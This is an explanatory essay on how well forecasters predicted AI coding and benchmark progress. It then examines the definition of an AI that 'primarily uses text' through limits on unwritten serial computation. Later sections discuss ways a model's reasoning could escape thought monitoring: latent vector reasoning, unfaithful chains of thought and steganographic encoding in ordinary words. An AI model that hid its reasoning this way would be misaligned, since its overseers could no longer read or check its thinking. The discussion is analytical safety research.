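A Metaculus user who forecasts a score or a date draws a curve showing how likely each value is. The site combines the curves into a community prediction and usually describes it with a median and two quartiles. Collectively, the forecasters think there is a 25% chance that the result will fall below the lower quartile, a 50% chance that it will fall below the median, and a 75% chance that it will fall below the upper quartile. If they judge their uncertainty well, about half of all results will fall between the quartiles.

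To look for bias across many questions, one can record where each result fell on its curve:

$$u_i=F_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the result of question $i$, and $F_i(x)$ is the probability the forecasters gave to a result of $x$ or less. A $u$ of 0.9 means they had given a 10% chance to a higher result. Unbiased forecasts produce values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If forecasters tend to expect too little progress, the values bunch towards 1.

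On Manifold, a share in an answer pays one unit of play money if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. Someone who thinks an answer is 80% likely expects to profit by buying at 0.72, and buying pushes the price up. A price of 0.72 therefore means that the traders' combined probability is roughly 72%. With only three traders, the price mostly reflects the opinion of whoever traded last.

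### The introductory problems

The closest thing to a forecast of the interview score is a Metaculus question group (2022) about the best top-1 score on the introductory APPS problems in each year from 2022 to 2025. It opened on 20 August 2022. Metaculus has published results for what appear to be the first two years:

| Year | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Official result |
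|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 6.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% | 7.08% |
| 2023 | 7 | 32.9% | 42.5% | 54.6% | 54.5% |

We can infer the years from the dates of the results. Both numbers appear in a table in *CodeChain*, where 7.08% is CodeRL's score, from July 2022, and 54.5% is the score of GPT-3.5 with CodeChain's own procedure, from October 2023. The second number can't be a result for 2022, and a much higher score was available by the end of 2024.

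Both results fell just within the interquartile range. The 2022 median was 4.8 points too high and the 2023 median was 12 points too low, which is respectable for so few forecasters.

But the 7.08% is hard to defend as the best score of 2022. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft report that code-davinci-002 scored 27.2% with one answer per problem, and 34.6% when they used their CodeT method to choose the answer. The first version of their paper, from July 2022, did not cover APPS, and they added these scores in a revision. Whoever settled the question may have read the earlier version or not known about the paper.

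Even without CodeT, there were higher scores before the question opened. The first Codex had reached 22.8% in 2021 and CodeRL 17.2% in July 2022, both by filtering a thousand programs per problem. Counting only the model's unfiltered answer, as the APPS paper did when it measured top-1 accuracy, would exclude these scores. But that rule would also make the 2023 result hard to count, because CodeChain's answer isn't a plain first draft either. CodeChain has the model write 20 programs, groups similar pieces of code from them, picks a typical piece from each group, and asks for new programs that reuse those pieces, for up to five rounds. GPT-3.5 scored 48.0% without these steps.

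If the 27.2% counts, the small official error for 2022 is the sum of two large errors that nearly cancel:

$$\underbrace{(11.9-27.2)}_{\text{misjudged progress}}+\underbrace{(27.2-7.1)}_{\text{settlement}}=-15.3+20.1=4.8$$

Forecasters expected a score less than half the 27.2% that code-davinci-002 could achieve, which was above the upper quartile of their forecast. The question resolved even lower than they expected, at 7.08%, near the lower quartile.

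Metaculus gave the community's 2022 forecast a score of +55.1 and its 2023 forecast −1.0, although the 2023 forecast was probably closer to the truth. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole range would score zero. Scores cover the whole time a question is open, so forecasters who start far off lose points even if they end up close.

The faulty number also distorts the trend. Official results rose by 47 points in a year, but the rise was 27 points when measured from 27.2%. A forecaster who trusted the official series would have expected much too steep a rise in the following years.

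### Why the later years were still open

Metaculus was due to settle the group by 31 December 2025, but the group was still open in June 2026. The delay may be due to the loss of Papers with Code, a website that kept tables of the best published scores. According to Coursera, the site shut down in July 2025.

The closure may have made the job harder, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The site's data is still public, and nothing suggests that Metaculus had used it for the earlier years. Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS*, a table rebuilt from the archive, contains neither 7.08% nor 54.5%. It lists CodeRL at 20% and code-davinci-002 at 31.9%. HyperAI's *Code Generation On Apps*, another version of the table, lists CodeT at 47.3%. Anyone settling the 2022 question from either table would have chosen a number at least four times the official one, unless someone changed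 the entries afterwards.

Metaculus was also late in settling another benchmark question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which was due in August 2025 and still unsettled in October. The closure may have affected both groups, or perhaps nobody had checked the literature yet.

The tables would also be hard to use because they date each score by the first version of the paper. MoTCoder's 68.4% on introductory problems appears under December 2023, although the team added newer models to the paper in 2025. Taking that date literally would mean replacing the official 54.5% for 2023 with a score from a model that almost certainly didn't exist yet.

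The obvious candidate for settling 2024 is 87.2%, which GPT-4o reached that November using LPW, a procedure in which the model plans before it writes code. In March 2025 the community prediction was 91.6%, presumably for the end of that year. If Metaculus settles 2025 on the same 87.2% because nobody published a better score, the forecast will count as slightly too high. But the best models of late 2025 would very likely have beaten 91.6% if someone had run them and the tests were sound.

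### The competition problems and general AI

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) is about coding problems solved on the first try. It opened a month after the APPS paper appeared and seems to refer to that benchmark's hardest level. In July 2025, the median forecast was 5 April 2027, with quartiles of 21 July 2025 and 12 November 2029.

The lower quartile is odd because it means that about a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed or were only weeks away. Some forecasters may have thought that a system had already qualified without anyone noticing. More likely, many had entered a date years earlier and never updated it. The question had 139 forecasters in March 2025 and 140 in July, so only one person had joined in four months of rapid progress.

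April 2027 was probably too late as a forecast of ability. OpenAI got a perfect score at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, well before that date, and by September 2026 an open model could solve more than 80% of LiveCodeBench Pro on the first try. The problems in both are probably at least as hard, on average, as the competition level of APPS. But the date may be too early as a forecast of a published APPS score. The best competition-level score in HyperAI's table is 34.8%, from GPT-4o with LPW, and the companies whose models could do far better no longer report APPS results.

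The question that contains the interview clause, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is even less informative. In October 2025, the community's estimate was October 2033. Systems could probably already solve 90% of the sound interview problems in October 2025, so nearly all of the remaining eight years would be for meeting the other three conditions, such as building the model Ferrari, or for meeting all four with one system. The estimate can't serve as a forecast of when AI will pass coding interviews, because it could move due to robotics or the Turing test.

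### Codeforces ratings in 2025

Traders on Manifold made a bolder prediction in April 2025, after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2,727. In the market *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, they gave a 72% chance that some model would reach 4,000 by the end of 2025, and only about a 2% chance that the best rating would be below 3,000.

The best human rating at the time was 3,985. By the Elo formula, a contestant at o3's level would be expected to beat one rated 3,985 about once in 1,400 contests:

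$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(3985-2727)/400}}\approx\frac{1}{1400}$$

The traders thought it likely that AI would close this gap within a year.

Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* covered nearly the same event, a rating above 3,985 by the end of 2025. Its probability was 69% in early January, with apparently three traders, and 42% later that month, with six. By April it had returned to 68%, close to the other market's 72%, and it later fell to 35%. Little happened in January to justify the 27-point fall, so the early swings probably came from a few traders disagreeing.

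No developer appears to have announced a rating above 3,985 by the end of 2025, so the favourite answer probably lost in both markets. No record has been found of how Manifold resolved them.

The traders were less wrong about ability than this suggests. OpenAI's system did better than every human team at the ICPC finals in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, but it took part outside Codeforces and received no rating. At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, OpenAI's system solved all five algorithmic problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. So AI overtook the best human programmers in contests, perhaps some months later than the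 traders expected. The markets, however, required an announced rating, and developers had found more impressive ways to demonstrate their systems.

### Forecasts on other benchmarks

The best-known case of forecasters underestimating AI progress is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark.

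The most striking miss was on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They slightly underestimated progress on a test of recognising actions in videos, and overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering. Steinhardt thought that most machine learning researchers would have predicted the MATH result less accurately, since this forecast had already seemed aggressive to him.

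Forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. Google published its Minerva model's result that day, raising the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, so the forecast was much too low. If Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been too high, though it would still have been a poor guide to where the field stood.

Forecasters did better in the second year. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which the Hypermind forecasters had thought plausible, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low. Steinhardt also entered forecasts this time, and the results came in at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so his median was a little too high for MATH and a little too low for MMLU. The Metaculus community did about as well as he did.

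In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked for bias more systematically. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI, and 69 of them had clear results by June 2023. Prieto computed $u$ for each of the 69, and the values were consistent with an even spread, so there was no sign of overall bias. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and these errors offset each other in the total.

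The forecasts were also not very accurate. On a scale where spreading probability evenly scores zero and higher is better, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. About 30% did worse than an even spread. Most of the questions came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the forecasters had seen little of the period of rapid public progress.

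The website AI Digest ran a survey asking for forecasts about AI in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants, who were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were almost exactly right on two, clearly too low on two and too high on one.

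Only the programming forecast was too high. Forecasters expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual best was 80.9%. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling, because it estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, and the models it had tested had solved 87% of the tasks between them. But OpenAI's later audit suggested that a model might not get past about 84% without remembering the original fixes. Models can pass some of the faulty tasks from memory, which would explain the combined 87%. If OpenAI is right, the forecasters may have judged the models fairly well but overestimated how many of the tasks were solvable.

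Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the result, compared with 70% for Cybench (a set of hacking tasks) and 58% for the combined revenue of three AI companies. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Do forecasters always expect too little?

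They don't, even on benchmarks. The table gives median or community forecasts, so a negative error means the forecasters expected too little.

| Benchmark and date | Forecasters | Forecast | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1% | About 68% | About −11 |
| APPS introductory, 2022 | Metaculus | 11.9% | 7.1% (official) | +4.8 |
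| APPS introductory, 2023 | Metaculus | 42.5% | 54.5% | −12.0 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Metaculus, March 2025 | 64.7% | 40.7% | +24.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
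| SWE-bench Verified, April 2026 | Metaculus | 84.7% | 83% | +1.7 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest level), April 2026 | Metaculus | 45.2% | 40% | +5.2 |

Six of the eleven forecasts were too low and five were too high. With the corrected APPS score for 2022, seven would be too low and four too high. The forecasts aren't independent or a random sample, so these counts show only that they did not all miss in the same direction.

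The two April 2026 forecasts come from Metaculus' *Virginia AI Security Initiative*, a set of questions that closed a month before the results were due. Its forecasters also expected a score of 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the result was 159. All three forecasts were too high, but each came from only seven or eight people, probably mostly the same ones.

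Forecasts that were too low have missed by more than forecasts that were too high. I compare them using odds, the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing, because percentage points limit how large some errors can be. A forecast of 88%, for example, can be at most 12 points too low. For MATH in 2022, the forecast odds were 0.127/0.873, or about 0.15, and the actual odds were about 1.01, seven times as high. The actual odds on Cybench were 2.8 times the forecast. The Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath was too high, with odds 2.7 times the actual odds, as was the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified, with odds 1.7 times the actual odds.

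The change over time makes sense, because few people in 2021 had seen a benchmark go from 7% to 50% in one step. By 2025 everyone who followed AI had seen such jumps repeatedly, and some overreacted. Epoch AI describes this happening with FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24% within weeks of the benchmark's release. People who answered the survey before o3's result guessed too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high on average.

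When a forecast was made also matters in judging it. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best score by 2025. The final community prediction was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but forecasting stayed open until 1 January 2025, when anyone could look up the answer. The community's 2021 prediction, made when the best score was still about 7%, would be a far better test.

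### Too few forecasters

Only six people made the 2022 APPS forecast, so the median could have moved by several points if one of them had read the Codex paper closely. Prieto found no link between the number of forecasters and accuracy, but the questions studied had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, so the finding is weak evidence about a question with six.

Small markets can also keep obvious mistakes for a long time. The Manifold market *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%* is about CodeContests, the benchmark that DeepMind built for AlphaCode. One user remarked that betting on the option for dates before 2023 looked like "free money" and guessed that the market was old and people had forgotten it. Traders in a busy market would have corrected the price within hours, but a price in a neglected market can be years out of date and still look current.

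Low participation makes forecasts noisier and leaves outdated ones in place, but it doesn't bias them in any consistent direction. Outdated forecasts are too pessimistic when progress speeds up. This is probably a problem for the competition-level question, which has 140 forecasters but gained only one in four months.

### Scores that nobody publishes

The remaining errors come from the questions' rules. Nearly all of these questions concern the best published score, which depends on someone choosing to run the test, follow the rules and report the result. The rules for MATH, for example, excluded calculators. GPT-4 scored 84.3% in August 2023 when it could run code, compared with that summer's official 69.6%, but the result didn't count.

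If the published scores are honest, this kind of error can only make measured progress look slower. It was probably small for SWE-bench Verified in 2025, because every large developer reported scores on it. For APPS, the error has grown each year. In 2022, a higher score had been published, but the settlement didn't include it. By 2025, most of the relevant scores didn't exist, because the strongest models had never been publicly tested on APPS.

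The 90% interview mark has the same weakness. The Metaculus clause partly avoids it, since a system could qualify without a public run, but Roger's rule still requires someone to show what a system can do on the benchmark. Forecasting when either question will be settled requires predicting how much interest people will take in a benchmark from 2021, which may be harder than predicting the models' progress.

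## What does it mean for an AI to "primarily use text"?

A published score of 90% would not be enough to settle Roger's market, which also depends on whether the first system to reach that score "primarily uses text". Roger is asking about the form in which a system carries its reasoning from one step to the next, rather than the kinds of data it accepts. The phrase is easy to misread because AI researchers usually sort models by modality, the kind of data they handle. A text-only model accepts only text, while a multimodal model also accepts images, audio or video.

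A model's input and its reasoning don't have to be in the same form. A model can take in a photograph of a whiteboard and reason about the problem in written English, while another can accept only text and reason in vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text*, the post that introduces the market, Roger asks the same question about the first AI to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges may send images and audio. A system must be multimodal to pass that test, but it could still count as primarily using text.

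To count as primarily using text, a system must meet two conditions. The "text bottleneck" condition limits how much it can compute without producing text, and the "long thoughts" condition sets a minimum for how much it computes in total.

### The text bottleneck

On Manifold, Roger rules out any path of more than 100,000 serial operations on which information doesn't pass through readable text. A serial operation is a heavy computation, such as a matrix multiplication, that has to wait for the one before it. Computations that run in parallel don't lengthen the path. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the longest path is only three additions if several pairs are added at once.

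Each layer of a model like GPT-3 has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's vector separately. Roger counts two serial operations in each. GPT-3 has 96 layers, according to OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), so one forward pass takes

$$96\times(2+2)=384\approx 400$$

operations. Then the model picks a token, and the count starts again.

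A single token resets the count because, as *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains, information from a late layer can get back to an early one only as a written token. Later passes can also look back at vectors from earlier passes, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. The longest path in GPT-3 that doesn't pass through a written token is therefore about 400 operations, however much the model writes.

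Roger says that GPT-4 generating 10,000 tokens would meet both conditions, which makes sense only if each token resets the count. Another of his examples, that GPT-3 generating 100 tokens would have text bottlenecks, obscures this because it might suggest that a longer answer wouldn't.

His example of a failure is an image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and cleans it up in many small steps, passing a partly cleaned image from each step to the next with no text in between. With 100 layers and 1,000 steps, information passes through 100,000 layers in a row. This exceeds the limit if the layers average more than one heavy operation each. At four per layer, the total is 400,000 operations.

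The result depends heavily on the number of steps. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that early diffusion models needed thousands of steps per image, but *Step Saver* (2024) gives a default of 50 for the later Stable Diffusion. At 50 steps, Roger's 100-layer model would use about 20,000 operations and stay well within the limit without producing any words.

### Readable, but not necessarily honest

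The text must consist mostly of words or pieces of words and make sense to at least some human speakers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which switched between English and Chinese, could qualify because a bilingual reader could follow it. A private language of invented symbols would not. Roger allows a few extra bits of information if they could be shown through colour-coding that people could understand, such as printing low-confidence words in red.

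The text doesn't have to be faithful, that is, to describe how the model reached its answer. A model might recall the solution to the even-substrings problem from its training data and then write out a sensible derivation it never used. The model would still meet the condition, because a person could read every word.

*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* distinguishes long chains of reasoning in vectors from reasoning encoded in the text itself. Roger's condition excludes the long chains but does much less to exclude encoded reasoning. In an earlier post, *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, he acknowledged that a model's English could be "packed with hidden information that humans can't read". He also admitted that his definition was fuzzy, and thought that a mostly opaque chain of thought shouldn't count just because people could understand small parts of it.

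A stricter rule, requiring the text to honestly represent the model's thoughts, would be hard to apply. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published in September 2026 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes a newer measure of unwritten computation and considers this requirement. Redwood decided against it because people could dispute the judgements involved and couldn't make them before training the model. Redwood's measure is looser than Roger's in one way, since it still treats a chain of thought as readable if ordinary training has garbled it.

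### Long thoughts

The long-thoughts condition requires at least one million serial operations in generating the answer. At 400 per token, that takes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{400}=2{,}500\text{ tokens.}$$

GPT-3 would fall short if it wrote 1,000 tokens, which would take 400,000 operations, but writing 10,000 tokens would take four million. A long problem statement adds little to this count, since a model can read all of it in one pass.

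Without this condition, almost any chatbot would pass by giving a short, immediate answer. Roger wanted to know whether AI systems would store their intermediate thoughts in text, partly because plans to make AI safe by monitoring its thoughts are more likely to work if those thoughts are in text. A system that doesn't think at length has few intermediate thoughts to store.

Roger compares the thresholds with the speed of the brain. If a neuron takes a millisecond to process a signal and fire, a brain can do 100,000 serial operations in 1 minute 40 seconds and a million in 16 minutes 40 seconds. An applicant in an hour-long interview would have time for 3.6 million. The 100,000 threshold seems to come from the earlier post, where Roger argued that people need minutes, and so more than 100,000 serial steps, to come up with a complex deceptive plan.

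The comparison is loose. A single matrix multiplication in GPT-3 can involve more than a hundred million ordinary multiplications, far more than a neuron could do in a millisecond. On the other hand, Roger notes that most of the tokens a model writes contain little useful information, so a model could reach a million operations partly by writing filler, and counting every token would overstate how much serial thinking it has done.

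### What passes and what fails

The table applies both conditions to some made-up systems, with four operations per layer and 400 per pass for the language models.

| System | Longest run without text | Total operations | Text bottleneck | Long thoughts | Primarily uses text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, writes 800 tokens | 400 | 320,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Text-only model, writes 10,000 tokens | 400 | 4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
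| Model that reads an image, then writes 10,000 tokens | A few hundred | 4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100-layer image diffusion model, 1,000 steps | 400,000 | 400,000 | No | No | No |
| 100-layer image diffusion model, 50 steps | 20,000 | 20,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Model that takes 3,000 latent steps, then writes 200 tokens | 1.2 million | 1.28 million | No | Yes | No |
| Model that takes 250 latent steps for each of 200 tokens | 100,000 | 20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

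The first row is the most likely to surprise a trader. If the first system to solve 90% of the interview problems handled only text but needed just 800 tokens for each, the market would resolve No. Someone who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the system had reasoned in some hidden medium.

A model that reads images can still count as primarily using text, because an image is only an input, which the model turns into vectors at most a few hundred operations away from the next written token. A model can also draw in the middle of its chain of thought without breaking the rule. A picture isn't text, so the operations used to make it count toward the limit between stretches of text, but a picture that takes 20,000 operations is well under that limit. Redwood knew of no model that generated new images in its chain of thought, although ChatGPT's models could transform images a user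 had supplied.

The last two rows involve latent reasoning, in which the model feeds the vector from one forward pass back in as its next input without choosing a token. A model of GPT-3's size could do this 250 times in a row and still meet the text bottleneck, since 250 × 400 is exactly 100,000 and the rule excludes only longer paths.

In the bottom row, the model writes a 200-token program with no chain of thought but takes 250 latent steps for each token. It meets both conditions because the program itself consists of readable tokens, so it would count as primarily using text even though it wrote down none of its reasoning. Even 13 steps per token would be enough to reach a million operations.

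The number of tokens needed also depends on the model's depth. A model with 32 layers does 128 operations per token, so it needs about 7,800 tokens to reach a million operations. The same 4,000-token chain of thought would therefore be a long thought for GPT-3 but a short one for the smaller model.

### Is the limit too generous?

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts Roger's definition but cuts the limit from 100,000 serial operations to 10,000. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for long reasoning in vectors.) Its reason is that current reasoning models do at most about 500 serial operations in a pass, so a model that did 100,000 would already be very different from them. Under the lower limit, a model of GPT-3's size could take only 25 latent steps in a row.

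Even 250 latent steps may be too many. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post by the same author about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who had been asking experts on circuit complexity (the theory of how many serial steps a computation needs) about such limits. The experts agreed that limiting depth gives useful guarantees only if the limit is very low. The post also cites a rough estimate from experiments on open models that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can handle tasks twice as long without writing anything down. Extra latent steps probably help less than extra layers do, but 250 of them could still allow a lot of hidden thinking.

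This is a good objection to using Roger's number as a safety standard. But a generous limit helps settle a bet, because few systems are likely to fall near it.

Readers who compare his number with newer ones need to watch the units. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in the November paper based on Redwood's proposal, count tiny operations on pairs of numbers, where Roger counts a whole matrix multiplication as one. For an ordinary model with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate the depth of a pass as roughly

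$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\bigr)$$

The logarithms appear because adding up $d$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 d$ rounds. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 numbers, so with 2,048 tokens of text the formula gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17), or about 8,000. That is 21 times Roger's count of 384 for the same pass. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 on their scale, where Roger's limit of 100,000 operations would be about two million.

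### What the rules leave open

Roger doesn't say whether a system must meet the conditions on every problem, on most of them or on average. This hardly matters for the text bottleneck, because an ordinary model has the same 400-operation path whether the problem is easy or hard. It matters a lot for long thoughts, because a reasoning model might write 800 tokens for an easy interview problem and 20,000 for a difficult one. Almost any efficient system would fail if every answer had to reach a million operations, while almost any reasoning model would pass if one long answer were enough. His GPT-4 example sounds like a typical answer, which suggests an average, but he doesn't say which problems to average over. That choice could change the result, because the system might write the most tokens on problems it gets wrong.

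Parallel samples also complicate the definition. Suppose a system writes 100 candidate programs of 800 tokens each and submits the best. It writes 80,000 tokens in total, but no program depends on another, so the longest path is still 800 tokens, or 320,000 operations. On a strict reading, AlphaCode's million programs per problem would not count as one long chain of reasoning. MapCoder could qualify because each call uses plans, code and error reports from earlier calls. Roger's wording is less strict. He says GPT-3 would qualify if it generated 10,000 tokens "within some scaffold", meaning software that calls the model repeatedly, and he doesn't specify that the calls must run in sequence.

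The sources also count serial operations differently. Roger counts two per attention block, while *13 Arguments* counts three, for a total of five per layer. With five per layer, GPT-3 does 480 operations per pass and reaches a million after about 2,100 tokens, compared with 2,600 on Roger's unrounded count. Whether a 2,300-token answer passes therefore depends on which count is used.

The rules also don't cover computation inside tools. A Python loop that runs ten million times probably adds nothing, because it contains no heavy operations in Roger's sense. But a tool could be a neural network. Sheffield and colleagues exclude tools from their measure, and Roger could do the same.

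Newer designs make it harder to tell where an unwritten path ends. Looped models run some of their layers several times before each token. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that this adds hidden computation, just as ordinary layers do. Counting the loops gives the right depth if information can return to an early loop only through a token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) describes looped designs in which information can return without passing through a token, so the unwritten path grows with the length of the answer even though each token gets only a few loops.

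Whoever applies the rules will often not know a system's design, since companies rarely publish the details. Roger says he will rely on "speculations about AIs architectures". OpenAI, for instance, has said only that the depth of its frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and it has never disclosed GPT-4's depth. That statement could still be enough to judge the text bottleneck if it refers to the longest unwritten path in a whole answer. A model twice as deep as GPT-4 would break the limit only if GPT-4 did more than 50,000 operations per pass, which at four per layer means more than 12,500 layers. If the statement refers only to the depth per token, Roger would also have to guess whether the design lets information bypass the text.

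## Why was text expected to win, and what could prove that wrong?

Roger's market grew out of an argument he published in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* combines three predictions about the first AI systems able to automate all mental work, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI:

- They will have large language models at their core.
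- Those models will not be able to find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
- They will solve complex tasks by writing English, or another language with plenty of text to learn from, and using it to hold their intermediate results.

Roger gave about a 20% chance that all three predictions would hold if AGI arrived before 2030. That sounds low for something he called likely because it covers three predictions at once. If they were independent and equally probable, each would have a 58% chance. They probably aren't independent, so we can infer only that he gave the prediction about text at least a 20% chance.

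### The case for text

Roger expected systems that think in something close to human language to beat systems that have to invent their own. His first reason was that human text packs a lot of knowledge into little space, and he thought that predicting it teaches a model far more than rewards can. A written solution of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 predictions to learn from, while a pass or fail from running a program carries at most one bit of information, however long the program is.

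The next step is the limit on a single forward pass. A model can do only about as many steps in a row as it has layers, and Roger expected models to stay below 2,000 layers until 2030 because deeper ones would cost too much to train. He assumed that the number of layers grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, so a model with 3,000 trillion parameters would have about

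$$80\times\left(\frac{3\times 10^{15}}{7\times 10^{10}}\right)^{0.3}\approx 1{,}960$$

layers. Roger called this highly speculative, and a fit to several families of models gave him 1,270 instead. Actual models are nowhere near either number. The deepest open model of 2025 that *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* mentions has 94 layers, and Sheffield and colleagues find that open models have barely grown deeper in recent years. Developers have had them write more instead.

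There is also a theoretical reason to think some problems need many steps in a row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, an ordinary computer can efficiently solve some problems that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. A model with few layers would have to spread the work over many passes.

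Writing is an easy way to get those passes. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can do up to $L\times T$ sequential steps. Most tokens contribute little, but if one in ten helps, 4,000 tokens still allow 400 times as many useful steps as a single pass. The model needs little extra training to use them, because its training data is full of examples of people working things out in words.

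The evidence for this was thin in 2023, when Roger had seen no convincing example of a language model doing well on a task that takes a skilled person more than a minute of continuous thought. Reasoning models have since done well on many such tasks, so this part of his argument has held up well.

The last step concerns sampling, the choice of one token at the end of each pass. Sampling throws information away, but Roger thought this was useful because it keeps the important part, removes noise and commits the model to one line of reasoning. In the even-substrings problem, a vector might hold partial versions of both the literal method and the fast one. Once the model has written "only the last digit matters", it can build on the fast method.

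Sampling also gives the model input that resembles its training data. To reason in vectors, the model would have to learn from scratch how to write and read them. Roger expected it to be rewarded for this too rarely to learn, because such a private code helps only if it works over a very long chain of thought.

Random choices help with reinforcement learning too. DeepSeek's method compares 16 answers to the same problem, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Without added noise, a model that reasoned only in vectors would repeat the same reasoning all 16 times and learn much less from the comparison.

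### Where Roger thought he might be wrong

Roger's main doubt was about reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct program whether or not anyone can read the reasoning behind it. With enough training, a model might develop a private language that is more efficient than English, or stop using written notes. Roger thought this would be hard, because the model would have to relearn how to read, write and reason.

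This part of his argument has aged worst. According to *13 Arguments*, AI companies once used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later training. When xAI announced Grok 4 in 2025, it implied that the two were about equal. Reinforcement learning now has far more opportunity to change how models think than it did when Roger was writing.

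A model's private language can look like ordinary text, and it would then still count as text in Roger's market. If a model is rewarded for correct answers but has limited space to write, it benefits from giving ordinary words extra meaning. This is a form of steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text.

He also acknowledged that new designs might fit many more steps into a pass, or that hard problems might need fewer steps than he thought. The second possibility matters more for coding interviews than for AGI. Interview problems are small, and a strong model might solve most of them after a few hundred tokens of thought, in which case it would fail the market's "long thoughts" condition.

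### How much a token leaves out

The best argument for latent reasoning is that a token carries very little information. An ordinary model ends each pass with a long vector, the hidden state, which Quanta Magazine (2025) describes as containing everything the model needs to predict the next token. The model picks a token but doesn't carry the vector into the next pass.

GPT-3 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries at most

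$$\log_2 50{,}000\approx 15.6\text{ bits.}$$

Its hidden state has 12,288 numbers. At 16 bits each, that comes to

$$12{,}288\times 16=196{,}608\text{ bits,}$$

or about 12,600 times as much. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, makes the same comparison for a model with 100,000 tokens to choose from and concludes that passing on the vector could transmit over 1,000 times more information. The true gap may be larger, because many tokens don't advance the reasoning. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* calls words like "the" and "is" "glue tokens" and complains that a model has to spend a whole pass on each one.

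However, these figures measure how much a vector could hold, and much of what it does hold may be useless for later reasoning. An ordinary model uses its last vector to predict one token, so a lot of the vector's content presumably concerns that token.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the model stores vectors from earlier passes, but only layers above the one that produced a vector can look it up. They call such stored work "depth-frozen". Suppose a 96-layer model works out at layer 60 that only the last digit matters. On later tokens, layers 61 to 96 can use that result, but layers 1 to 60 can't. To process that result through all 96 layers, the model has to write it down.

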